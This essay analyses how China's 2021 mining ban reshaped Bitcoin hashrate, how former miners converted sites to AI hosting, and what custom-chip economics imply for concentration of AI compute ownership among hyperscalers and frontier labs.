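China's reported hashrate fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30.5 EH/s in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The university's explanation is that many Chinese miners never stopped, but used foreign intermediaries until they were confident enough to switch to local ones, which are faster and so lose fewer blocks to rivals.

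If so, the August figures placed up to a quarter of the network in other countries when it was really in China. This error may also help explain Russia's apparent decline. The university suggests that political risk put miners off, but Russia's share would also have fallen if Chinese miners had been using Russian intermediaries and then stopped.

The choice of pools could also distort the figures. BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC started in China, so miners there may have been overrepresented among their customers. But miners elsewhere had little reason to pretend to be in China after the ban. The estimate of 21.11% for January 2022 is therefore good evidence that a lot of mining continued in China, but not of the exact amount.

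That was the last update of the university's map. The University of Cambridge's 2024 survey avoids the problem of false addresses but depends on who answers. It placed three-quarters of the reported activity in the United States and only 2.3% in Russia, and the university warns that the first figure is too high and the second too low. The university also cites an outside estimate of 36% for the United States, which is probably too low for mid-2024. The surveyed firms ran nearly half of the world's hashrate at the time, so their American sites alone would have had about 36% of the world total, leaving almost nothing for other American miners.

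Particle.news' *Bitcoin Mining Contracts as Global Hashrate Falls 5.8%* puts the United States at 37.4% of global hashrate in early 2026, followed by Russia. China's share is less certain. Some reports cited by the university describe mining there as much smaller than it once was, while others say it is still a meaningful part of the world total.

### What the ban reached

The Chinese government closed the large, visible sites within weeks. If about 90 EH/s stopped and about 40 EH/s was running in January 2022, Chinese mining was still less than half its former size six months later. But the ban hardly reduced the world's mining capacity, because the government let owners take their machines abroad, where it had no authority. Seizing the machines would have slowed the recovery, though Bitmain and its rivals could still have sold new ones to foreign miners.

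The ban also missed miners who hid by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines across many small sites. Even if all 40 EH/s had come from Bitmain's S19 Pro, which uses about 30 J/TH, these sites together would have needed 1.2 gigawatts. Mining machines work independently, so a miner who breaks up a large site loses some economies of scale but can keep mining.

After the ban, chip design stayed in China with Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan. Chinese mining pools lost market share to Foundry but survived, since a pool's members can connect from anywhere. The ban therefore affected where machines ran and who owned them much more than who designed them.

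### What AI can reuse

From 2024, miners began converting some of the American sites that had grown after the ban from Bitcoin mining to AI, because AI companies needed electricity quickly and the miners already had it.

Mining machines are no use for AI because they lack the matrix arithmetic and large memory that neural networks need. A miner converting a site can keep the land, grid connection, substations and some of the cooling equipment, but according to the University of Cambridge, most of the rest has to change. Mining machines are the size of a shoebox, while AI accelerators sit in tall racks and need fast links to one another. The densest racks need liquid piped directly to the chips. Miners can wait for the power to come back after a fault, but AI customers expect backup systems that keep the site running.

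The university cites estimates from J.P. Morgan that a site for hosting other companies' accelerators costs about $9 million per megawatt, or about $40 million if the firm also buys the accelerators. Equipping a site for mining cost at most about $1.2 million per megawatt. These costs, along with the need for permits and specialist staff, rule out conversion for many miners. In June 2024 the surveyed firms still used 98.5% of their power for Bitcoin and 0.46%, or about 34 megawatts, for AI and other high-performance computing.

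Core Scientific signed the best-known early contract, to provide about 500 megawatts of hosting for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Core Scientific expected $8.7 billion in revenue over 12 years, or about $165 per megawatt-hour if the site runs at full power throughout. At J.P. Morgan's rate, fitting out 500 megawatts would cost $4.5 billion, about half of that revenue, whoever pays for it.

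### Contracts, revenue and costs

By the second quarter of 2026 two former miners earned most of their revenue from AI. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026) took these figures from the companies' results:

| Company | AI and data-centre revenue | Mining revenue | AI share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | $136.7 million | $27.5 million | 83% |
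| TeraWulf | $31.9 million | $12.8 million | 71% |
| Riot Platforms | $23.2 million | $113.7 million | 17% |
| Bitdeer | $14.0 million | $197.1 million | 7% |

Other firms had signed large contracts but had so far earned little from them. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) puts the total value of Hut 8's AI contracts at $26.6 billion, and CleanSpark announced a lease worth $6.6 billion. Such totals cover many years, and payments usually begin only after the site is ready. Keel Infrastructure, formerly Bitfarms, shut down all its American mining in the second quarter, before it had any AI revenue.

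Converting sites to AI also meant writing off equipment. TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026) reports that Core Scientific took a charge of $266.5 million in the first quarter, $151.6 million of it for mining machines and the rest for the infrastructure around them. The company expected to have only one or two mining sites left by the end of the year. TeraWulf owned about 54,100 mining machines in March but was running only 35,500.

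Mining can earn as much as hosting, but a hosting contract can fix the price for a decade or more, and the tenant often pays for electricity. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026) reports median hosting revenue of $175 to $180 per megawatt-hour in the second quarter. In early September, a miner with Bitmain's S23 Hyd earned $179. By 6 December, at the income Belov reports, the S23 Hyd earned only about $84 per megawatt-hour, while a host's revenue under a signed lease would not have changed.

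Firms that bought their own accelerators had much higher revenue per megawatt-hour, which TheEnergyMag estimates at $807 for IREN, $924 for HIVE and $1,213 for Bitdeer. But they had to pay for the chips, find customers for them and bear the loss as newer chips made theirs obsolete. Bitdeer's AI business cost more to run than it brought in, despite having the highest revenue per megawatt-hour.

The fourteen companies in that comparison spent $18.6 billion on equipment and construction in a single quarter. Among the six that already had regular hosting income, spending was nearly 15 times revenue, so most of the return on these conversions depends on tenants paying for years. If a large tenant failed, the owner could not easily go back to mining, because it would have removed the mining machines and rebuilt the power and cooling systems around accelerators.

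### The fall in hashrate

Bitcoin's hashrate fell while these conversions were under way, but published figures for the fall differ widely, largely because some use single-day values and others use averages over months.

CryptoNewz's *Bitcoin Network Hashrate Drops to Lowest Level Since September Amid AI Shift* gives the highest figure for Bitcoin's peak hashrate, 1,157 EH/s in mid-October 2025. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin’s hashrate continues to fall as the price spike doesn’t convince miners* reports JPMorgan's estimate that October's average was 1,082 EH/s, a monthly record. These figures can both be right if the first is a reading over a few days. In May 2026 TheEnergyMag put the average for the fourth quarter of 2025 at 985 EH/s, but in August it used an updated series that gives 1,071 EH/s. The newer figure fits JPMorgan's estimates much better.

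| Period | Hashrate (EH/s) | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | 1,157 | Short-term peak | CryptoNewz |
| October 2025 | 1,082 | Monthly average | JPMorgan, relayed by CryptoSlate |
| October to December 2025 | 1,071 | Quarterly average | TheEnergyMag |
| January to March 2026 | 993 | Quarterly average | TheEnergyMag |
| April to June 2026 | 957 | Quarterly average | TheEnergyMag |
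| Late July 2026 | 868 | Probably a short-term low | *Bitcoin mining capitulation* |
| 14–27 November 2026 | 1,038 | Two-week average | BTC Mining Markets |

The network shrank by 10.6% in six months, measured by quarterly averages. Difficulty fell by about a fifth, from roughly 156 trillion in November 2025 to 124.93 trillion in June 2026. This fall is larger because it is measured from the highest setting to the lowest rather than between quarterly averages.

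The figures for listed miners differ for other reasons. TheEnergyMag works out each company's hashrate from the coins it produced, so the estimates reflect machines that were running and not all those a company owned. They fall into four groups:

| Date of article | Miners counted | Period | Change in hashrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Ten large miners | Fourth quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | −2% |
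| August 2026 | A larger group | Fourth quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | −13.4% |
| August 2026 | The same group without Bitdeer | Same | −21.2% |
| September 2026 | An updated group | Same | −15% |

The May figure is small partly because it covers only one quarter and leaves out Cango, which was shrinking fast. Bitdeer affects the total so much because it raised its hashrate by 44%, to 63.0 EH/s, with machines it designed itself. The 23% in the September headline also seems to leave out Bitdeer. That article estimates a drop of 56 EH/s for the whole group, and removing Bitdeer's growth gives almost exactly 23%.

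### How much of the fall was due to AI

Even the larger figures do not show how much hashrate was replaced by AI. Cango's hashrate fell from 44.8 to an estimated 16.5 EH/s, which accounts for about two-fifths of the decline among listed miners other than Bitdeer. According to TheEnergyMag, Cango was retiring inefficient machines, moving others to places with cheaper power, and leasing out some of its hashrate. The leased machines may well have kept mining for someone else.

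Listed miners also accounted for only 49 of the 114 EH/s that the network lost, and their share of the network barely changed, slipping from 34.4% to 33.3%. Some private miners may have converted sites too, but falling revenue gave many others a reason to stop. Bitcoin's price fell from about $126,000 in October 2025 to roughly $65,000 in February 2026, and Particle.news reports that many older machines could no longer cover electricity costs above about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

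*Bitcoin mining capitulation* also cites the halving of April 2024 as a cause, and compares a block worth $750,000 in October 2025 with one worth $197,000 in July 2026. But the halving had already taken effect by October 2025, so a block was then worth about $375,000. Its value therefore fell by 47%, entirely because the price of bitcoin fell.

The autumn recovery also suggests that much of the lost hashrate had not gone to AI for good. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) puts the 30-day average in late October at nearly 1,100 EH/s, about 13% above July. Bitcoin's price had risen from $63,000 at the end of July to about $81,000 by then. A site whose owner had removed its substations could not have returned to mining in three months. The extra hashrate must have come from idle machines that became profitable again, or from new ones elsewhere.

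When the price dropped back to about $60,000 in November, hashrate did not fall as far. It averaged 1,038 EH/s late that month, only 3% below the last quarter of 2025. As happened after China's ban, miners who left gave up their share of a fixed reward, and other miners took it.

Some of those others had close ties to chip makers. Bitdeer, which designs chips, raised its share of the network from about 4% to nearly 7% in six months. American Bitcoin, a listed miner, had a fleet of 28.1 EH/s in April 2026. TheEnergyMag reports that 18 EH/s of this came from machines the company bought from Bitmain by pledging 3,090 bitcoin instead of paying cash. If other large miners keep moving to AI, Bitmain and Bitdeer could gain more influence over who owns the remaining hashrate, even if they sell no more machines than before.

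### Who owns the accelerators

In most of the large conversions, the former miner is a landlord. Core Scientific, for example, owns or leases the site and supplies power and cooling, while CoreWeave owns the Nvidia GPUs and decides which customers can use them. Those customers decide which AI models to train or run. The landlord could cut off the electricity, as the operator of a mining site can, but doing so would break a contract that provides most of its income.

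The arrangement can include more companies. In September 2026, TheEnergyMag reported that a $35 billion deal between the AI developer Anthropic and the cloud company Lambda would involve Hut 8's data centre in Texas. In such a deal, Hut 8 provides the building and Anthropic gets the computing power.

J.P. Morgan estimates that hosting costs $9 million per megawatt and a complete AI service costs $40 million, so accelerators and related equipment make up more than three-quarters of the total. At those rates, a miner that converts a 100-megawatt site and leases it out invests about $900 million, while its tenant brings in and controls roughly $3.1 billion of hardware.

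IREN, HIVE and Bitdeer chose to own accelerators and rent them out, which lets them pick their customers but requires far more money. IREN raised $2.8 billion in debt for GPUs in 2026, on top of what it had already spent on sites and power.

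## 2015 to 2026: specialised AI chips and who owns them

CoreWeave runs Nvidia GPUs at former mining sites, but several of the largest AI companies also use chips that Google and Amazon designed for neural networks. Google was using the first of these, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in its data centres by 2015. In 2016, Magaki and colleagues asked when a company should design a chip for its own data centres. They began with Bitcoin mining, where firms had already done so on a large scale, and then applied their method to neural networks.

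### When a custom chip pays for itself

The method compares machines by total cost of ownership, which is everything the owner spends on a machine over its life, including the purchase price, a share of the building and its power equipment, electricity, and interest. The best design by this measure may be neither the most efficient nor the cheapest to build.

For 28 nm mining chips with a life of a year and a half, the design with the lowest total cost used 508 J/TH and cost $3.22 per GH/s. Machines made up 35% of that total, the data centre 38%, and electricity, at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, only 14%. The most energy-efficient design used 368 J/TH but cost $4.24 per GH/s because it needed more silicon. The design that was cheapest to build used 788 J/TH and cost $4.06 per GH/s in total because it needed more electricity and a larger data centre.

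To decide whether such savings justify the one-time design cost, Magaki and colleagues propose a "two-for-two rule". A custom chip at least breaks even if the yearly bill for running the computation on existing hardware is twice the design cost, and the chip halves the cost of each operation. Halving a bill of that size saves exactly the design cost. More generally, if the yearly bill is r times the design cost, the chip has to make each operation cheaper by a factor of at least:

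r ÷ (r − 1)

The gain a company needs from its own chip to recover the design cost falls from elevenfold to 1.1-fold as its computing bill rises from 1.1 to 11 times that cost.

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates these design costs at $2.76 million for mining and $4.30 million for deep learning, the use of large neural networks, for chips made at 28 nm. Its figures imply that the custom chips would do the same work as GPUs for about an 800th of the cost in mining and a 400th in deep learning. Both chips would easily pass the test for a company that spends $30 million a year on GPUs. In mining, custom chips would cut that to about $38,000, or $2.8 million with the design cost. In deep learning, they would cut it to about $76,000, or $4.4 million with the design cost.

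The 2016 paper gives a 1,057-fold gain for mining and a 199-fold gain for neural networks, but these figures are less reliable. The comparison covers three years of costs for GPUs and a year and a half for the custom chips. The paper's total cost for the neural-network GPU, $8,499 per trillion operations a second, is also lower than the $12,692 it gives for buying the GPU alone.

The later study also compared generations of manufacturing. The gains in the table follow from its cost estimates.

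| Process | Mining: one-time cost | Mining: gain over GPUs | Deep learning: one-time cost | Deep learning: gain over GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | $0.56 million | 12 times | – | – |
| 40 nm | $1.85 million | 570 times | $3.26 million | 180 times |
| 28 nm | $2.76 million | 800 times | $4.30 million | 400 times |
| 16 nm | $6.45 million | 1,700 times | $8.62 million | 990 times |

A mining chip could beat GPUs even on a very old process, as the first makers had found in 2013. The neural-network chip had to return results within a time limit, which ruled out any process older than 40 nm. Its maker would usually have to license designs for the links to other chips, and the early design work took about three times as long as for a mining chip. The minimum cost of entering deep learning was therefore nearly six times that of entering mining. Khazraee and colleagues also found that the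 newest process was rarely the best choice. Across the four uses they studied, 16 nm became the cheapest option only when the GPU bill reached about $6 billion on average.

The deep-learning gains are out of date. They came from comparing a simulated custom chip with Nvidia's Tesla K20X, a 2012 GPU with no circuits dedicated to neural networks. Nvidia rates its later H100 at about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 700 watts. That is about 20 times as many operations per watt as the custom server in the 2017 study, though the H100 benefits from a newer manufacturing process and simpler arithmetic. Magaki and colleagues also limited their method to large numbers of independent jobs. Answering many users' questions fits that description better than training a large model, in which thousands of chips must keep exchanging results.

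The rule still holds, and it favours large buyers more as the gain shrinks. Suppose a modern accelerator costs $500 million to design and has a gain of only 1.1 over the best GPU. Its owner would need a GPU bill of $5.5 billion a year to break even within a year, or a smaller one if it used the design for longer. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Google spent about $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025. Very few other companies could spread a design cost over so many chips.

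### From GPUs to chips for a single model

AI chips range from GPUs, which can run almost any parallel program, to chips that run one model.

| Kind of chip | Example | What it can run |
|---|---|---|
| GPU with matrix units | Nvidia H100 | Any neural network, as well as simulations and other parallel programs |
| Accelerator for neural networks | Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | Most neural networks, for training or for use |
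| Inference chip for one type of model | Etched Sohu | Trained models of the transformer type, including future ones |
| Chip with a single model fixed in silicon | Taalas HC1 | One version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with small adjustments |

Inference means running a model after its training, and a transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models.

Modern GPUs are already partly specialised. Since 2017 Nvidia has built matrix units into its data-centre GPUs, in which a single instruction can start thousands of multiplications. Fetching and decoding instructions is therefore a much smaller share of the chip's work than it was when people mined on graphics cards, so a custom chip has less waste to remove.

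TPUs give up some of a GPU's flexibility but can still train and run many different models. Software has limited their use more than the circuits have. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that two widely used programs for serving models, SGLang and vLLM, used to depend on Google's software framework, JAX, to run on TPUs. Since October 2026 both have had versions for PyTorch, the framework that Meta created, and most models need no rewriting. Google has also begun to specialise within its TPU line, with an eighth generation split into the TPU 8t for training and the 8i for inference.

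Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts the rated speed of Google's TPUv7, in operations a second, at about 2.3 times that of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 has about the same rating as the TPUv7, so on this measure the TPU has no clear advantage over a GPU of its own generation. Google may still save money by using TPUs, since it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them.

A chip's rated speed is a theoretical maximum, and its actual speed depends on the software and on how fast the memory delivers data. When a language model writes text, the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. A custom accelerator with the same kind of memory as a GPU also has to wait for this data.

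Google and Amazon both had large chip programmes of their own in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that each still accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year. These purchases are indirect evidence of how specialised AI chips compare with GPUs. Many of the two companies' cloud customers prefer Nvidia, and one analyst thought a shortage of TPUs had forced Google to buy more GPUs. But neither reason would have mattered much if a TPU had done the same work for a 400th of the cost, so any advantage over current GPUs must be far smaller than the one in the 2017 study.

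The narrower inference chips could gain more. A chip that only runs transformers can leave out circuits that other networks need. A chip with one model built in can store the parameters next to the circuits that use them, which avoids most of the wait for memory. However, a maker's speed figures are weak evidence of these gains, because the maker chooses the model, the number of users and the GPU set-up for the comparison. The Taalas chip holds a model with 8 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the most advanced models.

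A single-model chip also has to recover its cost before a better model replaces the one it contains. Suppose a company introduces a new model every six months, and each chip design costs $20 million to prepare and cuts the cost of inference by 90%. The two designs would cost $40 million a year, so by the two-for-two formula the company would need a yearly inference bill of about $44 million to break even. That is little for a leading AI company. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and about half of its computing power went to serving users. Delivery time is a bigger problem. If the foundry took three months to deliver the chips, as it did for 16 nm mining chips, half of the model's six months would pass before the first one arrived.

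### Who owns the stock

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The group's newsletter gives a slightly lower share of about two-thirds, up from about 60%. As of late November 2026, the published series ended with the last quarter of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the most AI compute, equivalent to about 5 million H100s or roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs provided almost 4 million of these, with a likely range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. The other four hyperscalers relied mainly on Nvidia chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total.

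The Herfindahl index for ownership was between about 1,150 and 1,600, equivalent to six to nine equal owners. This estimate uses about 2.3 million H100-equivalents for Meta and assumes that nobody outside the five had more than 5% of the total.

Epoch AI counts different chips in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's highest rating for 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the 16-bit rating. Epoch AI warns that the conversion ignores differences in memory and software, and that it works best for training, where arithmetic speed usually limits performance. In inference, where memory often matters more, two chips with the same rating can perform very differently.

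Epoch AI's count also leaves out the accelerators made by Meta and Microsoft, which make far fewer than Google or Amazon. It excludes chips smuggled into China too. One estimate puts these at more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s in 2024, which would add only about half a percentage point to China's share even if all of them were H100s.

Epoch AI knows much more about how many chips the makers sold than about who bought them. Google and Amazon rarely reveal their purchases from Nvidia, so Epoch combines analysts' estimates with the hyperscalers' spending and Nvidia's statements about its customers. Nvidia said its five largest customers provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and that other customers had led the growth. Nvidia's sales that quarter were therefore less concentrated than the overall stock of compute.

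Custom chips account for much of the difference, because Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or 14.2 million. Excluding Google's TPUs, they own about 10.2 million out of 16 million, or 64%. Excluding Trainium as well would lower the share further. But these figures don't show how concentrated ownership would be if nobody had designed these chips, since Google would have bought more GPUs.

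### Owning and using

The companies that develop the most advanced models often own little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
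| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the more reliable ones because OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google rents many of its chips to customers. Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but Google DeepMind may have had less than OpenAI.

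The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of all the compute that chip makers had sold. Their share of working compute was higher, because new chips can take months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that between 12 million and 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time. The five would have had 51% of the lower figure or 38% of the higher one. Epoch AI considers the higher figure more likely and concludes that their share was probably under half.

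Use of AI compute may become more concentrated even if ownership does not. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world total tripled. As an illustration, Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total between them and both kept up that pace, their share would double in about two and a half years. Epoch AI also notes that such growth could not go on for long without a large change in the economy, because spending on AI data centres and chips was approaching $1 trillion a year.

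Renting can quickly shift the use of compute from one company to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that belonged to its competitor xAI and held about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal would not change Epoch AI's ownership figures, because the chips stayed with the same owner. But a tenant depends on the owner to renew its contract. Anthropic and OpenAI have reduced their dependence on any single owner by renting from several, although one of those owners is Google, their competitor.

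### Custom chips leave their makers' data centres

Until 2026, the only way to use a TPU was to rent it from Google. *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) described Google's efforts to win over cloud companies that Nvidia had funded. Later in July, Google's executives said the company had begun to sell TPUs as hardware, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026).

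Meta was using TPUs to serve AI models by October, and Tom's Hardware reports that these chips are in Meta's own data centres. Hale (2026) writes in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* that Oracle will be the first major rival cloud to offer them, starting in 2027. ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026) reports that Crux AI, a new cloud company led by a former Google executive, also plans to build data centres and offer TPUs to any customer.

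The largest known commitment is Anthropic's. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes the figures from the documents for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. Anthropic has agreed to $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google. It has also committed $114.5 billion to Google Cloud and estimates that it could spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Parekh adds these up to a bet of roughly $400 billion on TPUs. That total probably overstates firm orders, because the documents do not give the TPU share of the Google Cloud contract and the last amount is only an estimate.

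Parekh relays a report that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, though the terms are unknown. OpenAI already uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and it was due to start using its own chip, designed with Broadcom, by the end of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that sales of TPU systems had contributed meaningfully to its cloud growth but gave no figure.

Amazon is about a year behind. Chen's *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, first suggested in the summer that it might sell Trainium to data centres it does not run. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) says sales will start in late 2027. Amazon was already testing the chips in other companies' data centres by November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of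 Systems Rollout* (2026) says it will offer complete systems instead of separate chips. Until sales start, outside users such as Anthropic have to rent Trainium. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana provided Anthropic with Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s.

Epoch AI plans to revisit its practice of crediting every TPU to Google. TPUs sold to Meta or Oracle would lower Google's share but not the five hyperscalers' combined share, because both buyers are among the five. TPUs sold to OpenAI or Crux AI would lower the combined share as well. Anthropic's leases are harder to classify, since Anthropic would control the systems for five years without owning them.

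The sales also will not make the supply of chips less dependent on one foundry, because TSMC manufactures TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia's GPUs. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links Amazon's decision to sell Trainium to the capacity available at TSMC.

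## Which parts of the Bitcoin pattern carry over to AI

Google has begun selling its AI accelerators to outsiders, and Amazon plans to follow. If AI went the way of Bitcoin mining, such chips would gather frontier compute in fewer hands. That prediction rests on four premises:

1. Specialised chips do the work so much more cheaply that general-purpose hardware drops out.
2. The task stays the same long enough for a chip to repay its design cost.
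3. Design costs rise until only a few designers are left.
4. Owners gather where power is cheapest and sites can be largest.

The last premise doesn't depend on specialised chips, since cheap industrial power already favoured large mining sites when people mined on graphics cards. AI compute could therefore become concentrated even if the first three premises fail.

### How much a specialised chip gains

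Bitcoin clearly meets the first condition, since mining chips soon replaced graphics cards. The gap between specialised chips and GPUs is far smaller in AI, because modern GPUs have their own matrix units.

AI chips are also harder to rank than mining machines. A miner can compare two machines by price and electricity use per guess. An AI company also has to consider the speed of a chip's memory and how quickly the chip can exchange data with others. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, that accounts for both, along with the usual count of operations per second. Companies with different workloads may reasonably choose different chips. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, by contrast, one producer can supply everyone because all buyers want the lowest cost per guess.

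New AI chips also do less harm to the owners of old ones than new mining chips do. Miners share a fixed prize, so if the network's hashrate triples and bitcoin's price stays the same, each existing machine earns a third as much. Global AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, yet Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year. Demand had grown even faster than supply. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. While demand grows like this, owners can keep older GPUs in use even if newer chips do the same work for less. If demand fell, the least efficient chips would probably become unprofitable first, as in mining.

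### How long the task stays the same

Bitcoin has used SHA-256 since 2009, and everyone who owns a mining chip has a reason to oppose changing it. AI developers, by contrast, introduce new model designs every few months. Nearly all of these designs rely on matrix arithmetic, so a TPU can run models that nobody had thought of when Google designed it. But a chip that can run only transformers, or only one model, has less time to earn back its cost.

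Changes in training methods could also affect who benefits from specialised chips. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, an essay on how AI companies might protect their hardware investments, considers one possibility in which training consists mostly of search, with many computers exploring different options and rarely exchanging data. Scattered owners could then pool their machines over the internet, as volunteers have done to train programs that play chess and Go. A company with a huge data centre could still use it, but might have paid 20% extra to put everything in one place.

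In the other, training becomes a long chain of steps, each of which must finish before the next can start. Adding more GPUs would no longer help, and the owner of the fastest single chip would win. If that chip completed each step 50 times as fast as the best GPU, a model that took the chip's owner six months to train would take a rival 25 years. The essay puts the probability of such a shift below 25% and suggests that a large company could insure itself by buying options on future hardware from Cerebras, which makes very large, fast chips. If the shift came, the company could use those options to cut off its competitors' supply.

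Bitcoin miners don't face an equivalent risk, because even a miner with slow machines starts earning at once. It gets a smaller share of each day's coins, but it can survive if its electricity is cheap enough. An AI developer earns nothing from a model until it finishes training it. The 50-fold advantage is only an assumption, but even with a threefold advantage, a model that takes the leader six months to train would take a slower developer eighteen, and the leader could have trained two more by then.

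### What it costs to design a chip

In Bitcoin mining, the number of competitive chip makers fell as design costs rose. Modern AI accelerators cost far more to design than mining chips, yet more companies now design them, including several hyperscalers and OpenAI.

AI can support more chip designers than Bitcoin mining because it is a much larger market. At early December 2026 rates, Bitcoin miners earned about $7.3 billion a year, so a chip that cost $500 million to design would use up about 7% of a year's earnings. Spending on AI data centres and chips was approaching $1 trillion a year, and the same design would cost about 0.05% of that.

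The cost of designing AI chips still keeps out most companies, and many of those that can afford it are already among the largest owners of AI compute. Chip design and ownership are therefore more closely linked in AI than in mining, where Bitmain has dominated chip design without owning most of the machines. Bitmain depends on selling machines, while Google earns money from its own products and from renting out computers. This allowed Google to keep all its TPUs until 2026, and it could do the same with a future chip.

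Arnosti and Weinberg's model suggests that a chip maker usually earns more by selling its chips than by keeping them for itself, unless selling brings in rivals who could not otherwise compete. Meta and Anthropic could already buy or rent Nvidia's GPUs, so Google could not have kept them out of AI by refusing to sell them TPUs. A hyperscaler whose chip was far better than anything on the market would have a stronger reason to keep it for itself.

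### Why AI owners build large sites

Cheap electricity matters much less to AI companies than to miners. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt of continuous power costs $438,000 a year. J.P. Morgan estimates that a complete AI service costs about $40 million per megawatt to build, so a year's electricity equals about 1% of the investment. For mining, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites an IREN estimate of $30 million per EH/s, including machines that use 15 J/TH. Those machines draw 15 megawatts per EH/s, so the investment is $2 million per megawatt, and a year's electricity equals about 22% of it. An AI company can therefore outbid a miner for a site and accept a higher electricity price to get power sooner.

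AI companies also have a reason to build large sites that doesn't apply to miners. Mining machines work independently, but the chips that train a model constantly exchange data. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre tens of gigabytes. An internet connection of a few hundred megabits a second has about a thousandth of the speed between servers. A large model also doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so even a single copy has to be spread over several chips with fast links between them.

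A mining machine that breaks down loses only its own guesses, but one fault in AI training can stop thousands of chips. In the usual training method, all copies of the model combine their results after every step, and none can continue until the others have finished. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

Limits on local power affect both mining and AI. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* quotes the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, as saying that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". The article suggests that a company could instead train one model across several smaller data centres, each built near a power plant with a few hundred megawatts to spare. In the economic models of mining, limited power leaves room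 for other owners, but an AI company that can link its sites can get round the limit and remain the only owner.

### The case for scattering

Specialised chips can also make computing power less concentrated. Mining chips at first brought many new suppliers into the market. As TPUs and Trainium go on sale, small cloud companies, universities and governments will have more alternatives to Nvidia.

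Old accelerators also stay useful for longer than old mining machines. An old H100 can still run new models if they fit in its memory. At the average American household price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses less than $3 of electricity a day. If hyperscalers sold their old chips cheaply, smaller organisations could buy a lot of computing power for the price of a few new chips.

Many uses of AI may not need a data centre. ForkLog reports that in April 2026 Alex Thorn, the head of Galaxy Research, suggested that AI might develop in the opposite direction from Bitcoin mining. Unlike mining, AI started in giant clusters, but Thorn expects scarce data, limits on how much text a model can take in at once, and memory bottlenecks to slow progress at the frontier. Open models, whose developers publish the parameters, would then catch up and become small and cheap enough for people to run on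 their own devices.

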